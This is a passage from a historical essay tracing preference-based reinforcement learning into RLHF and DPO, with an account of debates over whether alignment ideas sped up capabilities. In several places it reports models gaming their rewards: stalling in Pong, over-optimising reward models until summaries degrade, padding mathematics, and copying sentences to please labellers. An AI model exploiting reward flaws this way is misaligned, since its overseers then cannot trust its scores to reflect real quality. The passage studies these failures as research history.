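The lack of human participants had little to do with limited computing power. Knox and Stone had recruited dozens of volunteers for TAMER, and a person could have answered APRIL's 15 questions in one sitting. So researchers could have filled this one gap in the evidence in 2012 without deep learning.

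*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) paired a human judge with a real robot. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by the same three authors, used the e-puck, a small wheeled robot made for research and teaching. APRIL had treated every answer as correct, but the new method allowed for mistakes, including those of a judge who loses interest because both runs are equally bad. It assumed that the chance of preferring the better run rises linearly with the difference in score, from 50% for runs with equal scores to 100% at some threshold. With a threshold of 2, a difference of 1 gives 75%, close to the 73% given by the Bradley–Terry model.

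### What held the field back

By the time deep learning reached the subject, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) could compare sixteen lines of work. It sorts them by whether the program learns a policy, a model of which action is preferred, or a score for behaviour. The four methods above cover all three. Wirth and colleagues considered scores an important advance towards practical use, especially scores for single steps, because a program can add those up and use them with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model has essentially this role in RLHF.

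On the standard small tasks, good methods needed between 5 and 40 comparisons. A few methods also worked on other tasks without deep networks. One group taught a robot arm to pass a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running, using comparisons and ratings from the people who took the bottle. Performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Another group's program planned movements for 35 household tasks, such as carrying a knife past a person, and learned from users who picked the best of five suggested paths or corrected one. These results from 2013 to 2015 are evidence against the inertness view, although both groups relied on a compact, expert-designed description of the robot's movements.

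Most methods scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features, so somebody had to supply features that made the goal simple to express. This reliance on supplied features was the main obstacle. Searching directly for a policy worked for up to about a hundred parameters. The robot in the maze built its own features, but the number of situation types grows exponentially with the variety of its readings. Eight infrared sensors produced fewer than a thousand types at a coarse setting, but a camera with thousands of pixels would have produced far too many to be useful.

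Kernels, a mathematical technique, could represent more complicated scores but became too slow on large problems. A method from 2017 removed this limit by using a deep network for the score. Wirth and colleagues list it in the same table as the work of 2011 and 2012. They note that it needed several hundred comparisons and call for better ways to choose them.

Plenty of data could not make up for poor features. The largest project in the survey that used human judgments trained a program to evaluate chess positions from 2.12 million preferences extracted from commentators' notes. The program had only 15 features, and it approached but did not surpass a good hand-written evaluation function.

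The methods also generally needed both attempts in a comparison to start from the same situation, since otherwise a judge might prefer the luckier start to the better behaviour. Many needed a simulator or an exact model of the task as well. Researchers used so many variations of the test problems that Wirth and colleagues could not say which method was best.

### One subject or two

Riad Akrour, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these methods, now regards PbRL and RLHF as the same thing. In slides for a talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), he joins the two names with "a.k.a." and adds that people mostly use "RLHF" for training language models. He also groups the 2012 action-ranking method with direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method for language models, because both learn a policy from comparisons without first learning a reward.

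In both the early and later methods, people compare two attempts, a program fits a score to their answers, and an agent learns to score well. Akrour and colleagues had all three steps in 2011, which is good evidence for the view that the ideas came first. The later methods did not need a new concept of what a comparison means, but much of the detail changed.

The early researchers put most of their ingenuity into asking the judge as few questions as possible. Researchers using deep networks gave up much of this, because finding the most informative run to show the judge means solving a new reinforcement learning problem between questions, which is slow and unreliable with a deep network. Their methods usually choose from runs already recorded. Akrour says deep methods need 500 or more judgments, calls this "unrealistic", and contrasts it with the far smaller numbers in the 2017 survey. The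 comparison is somewhat unfair to deep methods, since the smaller numbers come from much easier tasks.

Whether 500 questions are too many depends on who has to answer them. Akrour wants to help individual farmers decide when to plant, water and fertilise, according to how each of them weighs yield against other concerns. Answers pooled from several people would not reflect one farmer's priorities. A company that wants one language model for millions of users can pay many people and pool their judgments, so RLHF for language models did not have to solve the problem that APRIL was designed for.

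Language models also avoid two difficulties that the robots had. First, two answers to the same question always start from the same situation. Second, Akrour and colleagues found that randomly chosen policies were usually too dull to rank, so they needed a special procedure to find the first two worth showing. A language model has already learned to write from a huge amount of text before anyone compares its answers, so a judge can usefully compare even its early attempts. The methods of 2011 and 2012 could not have provided this second advantage, which comes from deep learning and large-scale training.

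Researchers commonly tested early preference-based reinforcement learning methods with simulated judges. In 2024, Akrour observed that most research in the field still used them, and that little was known about how well they match real people.

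## Neural networks trained on human preferences, 2017 to 2026

In the preference-based experiments of 2011 and 2012, programs made the comparisons, and most of the methods needed a short list of useful features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to make the comparisons and trained a neural network to predict their answers. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and by 2022 had used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

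### Learning from short clips

A deep reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can judge all of it. Like TAMER, the new method learns a model of the person's judgments and uses its predictions as the reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent practises, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
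2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The program adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r̂ is the network's reward for a single step, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

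exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / ( exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2) ).

The person judges whole clips, but the fitted network gives a reward for every step, which is what the agent needs.

Under the plain formula, a person chooses a clip that is 10 points worse only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a single slip could badly distort the network. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the probability of that choice to 5%. They also trained several reward networks at once and asked people to compare the clips on which the networks disagreed most. This method was a crude substitute for APRIL's way of choosing questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

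They first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent. Many such tasks end when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal, so they removed those endings. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful to equally useful compared with those of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. But human answers were more useful on a task with a four-legged "ant", apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, an instruction that worked as reward shaping.

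Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. With the simulated judge, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, though, the agent trained on human judgments did better than the one trained on the game's own score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

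These tasks already had a reward function, so the more important test was to teach behaviours that had none. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to keep level with other cars, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the experiments don't show how well someone outside the team could teach a new behaviour.

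When the program collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network learned only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### What the 2017 method took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues describe their debts unusually clearly.

| Earlier work | What the 2017 method shares with it | What changed |
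|---|---|---|
| Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, from 2012 | Fit a score to comparisons, then learn to score well | A neural network in place of a weighted sum, and clips in place of whole runs |
| Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012 | Comparisons of short clips | A learned reward in place of a target policy, no need to restart from a chosen state, and human judges |
| TAMER, 2009 | A learned model of human feedback | Tasks that need far more practice |
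| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | A person and a machine pursuing the person's reward | The person can act only by stating preferences |

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and name scale as their main contribution. Because people compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times the human time. They also cite Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inferring rewards, and they chose their type of reinforcement learning algorithm partly because it had worked in Ho and Ermon's imitation method.

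The ideas-first view depends on descent, and this is clear evidence of it. The 2017 team did not have to rediscover how to learn from comparisons, but they needed reinforcement learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, one for the robots and one for Atari, and a reward network that could work without hand-made features. Their continuous tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's. The inertness view is right that most of these behaviours were out of reach in 2012.

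The change of scale also made it less important to reduce the number of comparisons, an early concern that APRIL had been designed to address. Training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Because these costs were so close, Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further.

### Language models and the penalty for drifting

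OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI, because a goal written slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labellers read the start of a text and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a single number.

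The researchers at first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to better text. MacGlashan had found the same problem with ratings of a virtual dog two years earlier.

The reward that the language model learned from was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If the model in training is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some response, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69. The average of this logarithm over the model's own responses is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

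The penalty keeps the model's responses varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the labellers judged, because the reward model's scores are unreliable on other kinds of text. In the style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model received high rewards for gibberish such as "easily easily easily".

A coding error once reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty during training, while the researchers were asleep. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but the model wrote whatever labellers would like least. Labellers were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text.

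The 2012 methods had the central equation for learning from comparisons, but they lacked the penalty for drifting from the original model, which is important for keeping a large language model from going wrong. Their agents didn't need it because they started with no skills worth preserving. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from work by Jaques and others, published from 2017 onwards, on adjusting models that generate sequences.

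After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood, and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarising went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The model learned to copy sentences straight from the source, which it did in 98% of cases for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the article even more.

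Copying does make a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries from the model and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained on demonstrations. But copying is also quick to check, and they suspected that some labellers judged summaries mainly by whether the text was copied. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four samples about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40% of the time. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

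### Better judges and too much optimisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to improve the quality of human judgments. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches so that they could check the quality. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

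"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train models in the style of GPT-3. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from demonstrations. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, but about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained on demonstrations came from writing longer summaries, which hold more information. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

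Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with demonstrations is not quite fair, because the project used thousands of hours of labellers' time and nobody put the same effort into writing better demonstrations.

They also measured the effect of optimizing too heavily against the reward model. They trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse with further training, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. Optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human one, also improved summaries before making them worse, but quality peaked earlier and at a lower level, so the learned reward was the better target.

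Stiennon and colleagues cite the 2017 paper, but they also trace their reward model to "learning to rank", the study of how to order search results. Preference-based reinforcement learning was therefore not the only source of the idea.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

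1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict them.
3. The model answered 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and reinforcement learning raised its scores from the reward model, minus the penalty for drifting.

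Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. They preferred the full InstructGPT to the model from the first step, which had only imitated good answers, 73% of the time, so by this measure learning from comparisons improved on learning from demonstrations alone.

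On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Training also made it worse at some standard language tests, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training.

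InstructGPT's 40 labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. To test whether the model had learned only their tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired other labellers who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. But the new labellers came from the same hiring companies, and neither group was made up of the customers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim alignment to human values more broadly.

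### Dropping the separate reward model

RLHF is awkward to run because developers have to train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then use it to score the language model's own answers, and then train the language model on those scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn directly from the comparisons.

Their derivation starts with the goal of RLHF, which is to find the policy π that maximises

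E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where π_ref is the starting model. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) adds up π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, so that the probabilities sum to 1. To see that this is the best policy, rewrite the goal as

β log Z(x) − β E[ log( π(y|x) / π\*(y|x) ) ].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same.

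The formula closely resembles the one for maximum-entropy IRL, with the starting model added, and it has the same difficulty, because nobody can add up Z over every possible text. Ziegler and colleagues had used the formula in 2019 to estimate how well a perfect learner could do. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, training therefore minimises

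−log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ),

where σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. No separate reward model appears in this expression, because the language model's own probabilities take its place.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time, so A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost always gives A.

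In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with its usual algorithm, PPO, and did as well or better at summaries and single replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats DPO's derivation and describes its training as simpler and more stable.

DPO also has links to IRL. Stefano Ermon and Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the DPO paper, had worked on the 2016 methods of adversarial imitation and guided cost learning, respectively. Guided cost learning had to estimate Z from a robot's movements, whereas in DPO Z cancels. As in IRL, more than one reward fits the same data. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so Rafailov and colleagues could choose the version of the reward that was easiest to compute.

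One drawback of DPO is that it normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The Pong agent had failed when trained that way. In the 2019 summarising experiments, labellers preferred a model trained on fresh comparisons about two times out of three, although fresh comparisons made no difference in the style tasks. These experiments used separate reward models, which DPO does not, so they suggest a weakness in DPO but don't test it directly.

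### Why OpenAI built larger models

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers at OpenAI. He has said that OpenAI made its language models larger partly so that training on human preferences would work. If so, an idea from alignment research helped cause a major advance in capabilities.

The earliest version comes from Amodei's 2019 interview with the journalist Karen Hao, who quotes it in *Empire of AI* (2025). After the backflip work, Amodei wanted to move to language, but GPT-1 was too limited. He told Hao that people should be able to give the model feedback, and that the model had to be capable enough for "a meaningful conversation" about what humans value and prefer.

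A later, stronger version appears in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, in which Amodei calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". The Decoder reports that he similarly described GPT-2 and GPT-3 as by-products of safety research that had failed to work on GPT-1.

In both versions, the training method came first and small models were an obstacle. But in 2019 Amodei was describing what he wanted from a language model, and "the whole reason" is a much stronger claim. In Hao's account, Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, already planned to make it larger because the first results were promising, and Amodei's project joined that work.

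Other motives were even more prominent by the time of GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei had come to think larger language models were perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, and wanted OpenAI to get there first and hold back the release. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, and other leaders wanted to raise the company's profile or make the biggest possible bet. Microsoft was considering an investment, and Bill Gates wanted to see a model that could digest books and answer questions about them.

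Amodei has given other reasons. He told Fortune (2023) that the group who left to found Anthropic believed that more computing power would keep improving the models, but that scale alone was not enough. In an interview published by the investment firm a16z, he recalled how well GPT-3 wrote code after seeing very little of it, which convinced him that further scaling would work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that safety work requires large models, and that they let researchers study problems that smaller models don't have. Another founder says in the Anthropic recording that the safety team also studied scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take safety seriously, and Amodei agrees.

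Documents from the time support a weaker version of his claim. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* describes the 2019 work as a way to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Ziegler and colleagues say the work matters for both capability and safety. Neither says that OpenAI built GPT-2 for this purpose.

The 2019 experiments also help explain what "not smart enough" means. One of them used a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1. After training on between 20,000 and 60,000 answers from a simulated judge, it wrote cheerful text nearly as well as if it had been trained directly on the judge's scores. The training procedure could therefore work on a model that small, but a model that can only be made more cheerful is of little use for discussing human values, the purpose Amodei had described to Hao.

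There is therefore good evidence that preference learning was one reason for building GPT-2, and weaker evidence that it was the main reason for building GPT-3. The people waiting for models strong enough for RLHF also helped to build them, partly because they already had the idea of RLHF. This counts against the inertness view, though its supporters can still say that RLHF had to wait for those models.

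### Checked answers, AI judges and old faults

Reward models trained on preferences are least needed when a program can check the answer. In Gao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the reward for correct answers produced nearly all of the improvement.

Many requests have no correct answer to check. Of the customers' prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% asked the model to classify something or answer a question. A program can't easily decide which of two stories is better, so training on such requests still needs someone's judgment.

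An AI can also make the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which people write a set of criteria and a language model uses them to compare answers. Anthropic calls its version "constitutional AI". Its founders recall that their first designs were complicated, until they realised they could give the model a multiple-choice question and tell it what to look for. This replaces most of the human labour, and a network can learn from the AI's choices in the same way as from a person's. None of these papers measures how much human comparisons, AI comparisons and checked answers each contribute to the leading models of 2026.

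Models still learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. Since the 2020 summarising experiments, Gao and colleagues' model has padded its mathematics to earn more reward, and leading models have pursued the visible reward in text versions of grid worlds. The grid worlds used a written rule to set that reward, so they show that better models still exploit a bad reward, but they don't test a reward model trained on preferences.

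Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of their reward model raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as a single human judge, but it was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76% of the time.

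Making a reward model larger can't correct faults in the labellers' judgments. If labellers check only for copied sentences, their choices look the same as those of people who like copied sentences, just as Alice's procrastination had looked like indifference to her paper. A larger network would predict those choices more accurately and so reward copying more reliably. In 2019 the researchers noticed the copying because anyone can compare a summary with its article. Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge them.

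## What the cases share and where they differ

The six methods from before deep learning differ in how much they are still used. Researchers still use the reward shaping formula exactly as Ng, Harada and Russell wrote it in 1999, but they hardly use the 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm to train language models. For each method, the table lists which parts of its mathematics are still used, how people used it before deep learning, what it lacked, and how it connects to later work.

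| Method | What survives | Use before deep learning | What it lacked | Link with later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, 1999 | The whole formula | Two grid worlds, where better starting values would have done as well | A source of good potentials | Several papers from 2026 build on it; the Delta method of 2024 seems independent |
| IRL, 2000 | The condition a reward must meet, and its ambiguity | A grid of 25 squares and the mountain car | Learned features and a model of human error | Shares an author with CIRL; the 2017 work on human preferences cites it |
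| Apprenticeship learning, 2004 | Matching an expert's totals | LittleDog crossed rough ground | Learned features | Supervised fine-tuning only resembles it |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, 2008 | The exponential formula | Predicted taxi routes in Pittsburgh | Learned features and a way to do without a map | Guided cost learning and GAIL build on it |
| TAMER, 2009 | Predicting a person's judgments | Novices trained programs to play Tetris | Learned features | The 2017 work names it as a source |
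| PbRL, 2011 to 2012 | Fitting a score to comparisons | Simulated tasks with simulated judges | Learned features and human judges | The 2017 work follows "the same basic approach" |

Five of the six methods lacked learned features, and reward shaping lacked learned potentials. These missing pieces explain more of the delay than anything else in the table, but they don't settle the dispute, because slow computers were only part of the reason for them.

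The early methods that were useful got good features from outside the learning algorithm. The taxi model took them from a road map, and engineers designed LittleDog's. The chess program, by contrast, had millions of preferences to learn from but too few features to make good use of them. So a method's usefulness before 2012 depended at least as much on the available features as on the quality of the idea.

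Two of the missing items had little to do with computing. PbRL lacked human judges, and IRL lacked a model of human error and still has no good one.

### Three ways to date an idea

We can date an idea from when someone stated the problem, when a method worked on a small or carefully prepared task, or when a method worked in a system meant for general use. Methods for learning from comparisons worked on small tasks in 2011 and in a general-use system, InstructGPT, in 2022. Kalman posed one version of the problem of inferring goals in 1964, and Russell posed another in 1998. Ng and Russell had a method for small grids in 2000, and Ziebart and colleagues had one for a city's taxi routes in 2008. Nobody has a method that reliably infers what people want in general from what they do.

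Supporters of the two views disagree partly because they use different dates. A supporter of the ideas-first view can say that learning from comparisons arrived in 2011, and a supporter of the inertness view can say it arrived in 2022, even if they agree on what happened.

Researchers often moved quickly from a stated problem to a method for small tasks, and they needed little computing to do it. The shaping theorem came a year after the circling bicycle, and the first IRL algorithms came two years after Russell's paper. This speed fits the ideas-first view. Extending the methods to general systems took longer and, for learning from comparisons, required deep learning, which fits the inertness view.

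Goal inference fits neither view well. The largest systems now use far more computation, but the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described remains.

Theory sometimes came after practice. In 2012, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* set out a general framework that allowed for pairs of policies that cannot be ranked. In 2020, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* gave the first general analysis of how well such a learner does after a limited amount of experience, three years after neural networks began learning from human comparisons.

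The 2020 analysis also found that there may be no unique best policy if the judge's preferences between attempts are completely consistent. A small example shows how this can happen. Rank nine possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and suppose each policy leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability:

- policy A leads to 2, 4 or 9,
- policy B leads to 1, 6 or 8,
- policy C leads to 3, 5 or 7.

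A judge who always prefers the higher outcome will prefer policy A to B five times in nine, B to C five times in nine, and C to A five times in nine, so each policy loses to one of the others more often than it wins. The Bradley–Terry model removes this problem by assuming that people respond to hidden numerical rewards with some randomness. The 2017 researchers made that assumption because it worked.

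### Descent and resemblance

The clearest link is between the preference-based work of 2011 and 2012 and RLHF, because Christiano and colleagues said in 2017 what they had taken from that work and what they had changed. Guided cost learning and GAIL also openly built on maximum-entropy IRL, and one author from each of those two papers later co-wrote the DPO paper.

In other cases, people noticed the resemblance to earlier work only afterwards. Christiano set out his own proposal before comparing it with the 2004 algorithm. Gao and colleagues apparently arrived at a version of the shaping formula on their own. The original formula could have saved them that work, but only if they had known it applied.

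In most cases, alignment also became a purpose only later. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites later researchers who used IRL to model behaviour, as Russell had first proposed, by working backwards from an assumed plan to a person's goal. Nearly two decades passed before The Gradient presented the same work as a step towards machines that learn from people.

This limits how much these cases support the ideas-first view. Roboticists, engineers and a few people interested in animals worked out useful theory before there were systems that needed aligning. That is good evidence that people can develop such theory early, but much weaker evidence that someone who sets out to prepare for future systems will choose the right theory.

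### The evidence for ideas first

Very little of the mathematics has changed. The shaping reward is still γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The exponential formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes reappears in guided cost learning, with a neural network in the exponent, and in DPO, where it is multiplied by the starting model's probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational people applies unchanged to larger models.

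Earlier work on comparisons and maximum-entropy IRL helped later researchers, who built on it instead of having to invent it themselves. The survival of a theorem about all MDPs does not show that it helped anyone, because the theorem was bound to stay true.

DPO is harder to explain on the ideas-first view. Its derivation needs only exponentials, logarithms and the Bradley–Terry model, so a researcher in 2008 could have followed every line. If only implementation had to wait, somebody could have published DPO then. But a method for improving a model while keeping it close to its starting point is of little interest until there is a model worth staying close to. Large language models provided both a reason to develop such a method and the means to do it.

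### The evidence for inertness

Two experiments each come close to testing an old idea with and without deep learning. Deep TAMER learned to play Bowling from screen images, and guided cost learning trained a robot to pour almonds. Versions with simpler models failed at both tasks.

An even better example, which the table leaves out, is the obvious way to give a machine a goal, telling it what you want in ordinary language. When Knox and Stone were developing TAMER, programs could follow advice in ordinary English only in narrow domains, after people had labelled many examples of the language by hand. People now routinely instruct language models in plain words. The models gained this ability mainly from training on huge amounts of text, and the early research on advice contributed little that is visible in the methods of 2026.

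Much the same happened with human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers, including Russell, were debating whether AI could ever understand them. Models then gained much of that understanding as a by-product of training on human writing. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

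Several faults seen in large models had already appeared in smaller systems, so they are weaker evidence of a difference between the two than they first seem. A language model that pads its solution to collect more reward is doing what the bicycle agent did in 1998. Knox and Stone found that agents could earn more predicted approval while doing worse at the task, years before Stiennon and colleagues saw summaries get worse as their scores rose.

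Scale did make it easier for the judge to be wrong. Judging a summary takes careful reading, whereas anyone can see whether a toy car has reached the top of a hill. OpenAI's labellers often chose differently from its researchers. The early experiments with simulated judges could not have revealed this problem, because a program that checks the true score makes no such mistakes.

### Building the models an idea needs

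An alignment idea can also give people a reason to build capable systems, which both views treat as arriving from outside alignment research. Similarly, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which looks at recent language research in light of its history, recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for it.

At OpenAI, preference learning needed a better language model. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls a mid-2017 prototype that applied preference learning to an older type of language model and did not look promising enough to scale up. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, quotes Geoffrey Irving, who started the language-model team there, on what came next: "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei gives a similar account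 of why OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

If this is right, the inertness view is wrong to treat progress in capabilities as independent of alignment work. The ideas-first view also has a problem, because an early idea may do harm before it is needed by speeding up the development of the systems it was meant to make safe.

*What just happened?* goes further and argues that people at the leading companies came to justify almost any capabilities work as alignment. One example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, which the essay describes as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. John Schulman, who led the work, argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Much of this account rests on the writer's memory and conversations, though, and the motives for building larger models were mixed. There is also no sign that reward shaping or IRL led anyone to build a bigger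 model, so this reading applies mainly to RLHF.

### Should they have waited?

Christiano wrote his 2023 essay to defend the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. They therefore had little interest in its deeper difficulties, such as how to judge actions whose consequences people can't evaluate. Getting the basic method to work would let people study those difficulties. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning a reward from people.

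He thinks the downside was small, because others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. *What just happened?* objects that people can use this argument to excuse speeding up nearly anything, since they can always assume that some other bottleneck will slow things down later.

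In the comments, Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model, and thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. His final estimate was that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

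The InstructGPT results partly support Habryka, since labellers usually preferred the full model to one that had only imitated good answers. But they don't show that the public would have rejected a chatbot trained on imitation alone. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and, commenters guessed, had not been trained with RLHF. Another commenter noticed that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

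The objection Christiano finds most compelling is that people could have waited. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 but started working on later models. In the meantime, he and others could have studied approaches that work at a smaller scale. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

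Christiano concedes a lot to the inertness view here, though he did more than most to put an early idea into practice. He also expects the great majority of effective safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to being dangerous. His defence of RLHF therefore only partly supports starting early. He thinks it was right to build the basic method as soon as it was feasible, so that work on the next problem could begin.

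### Work that has to happen in order

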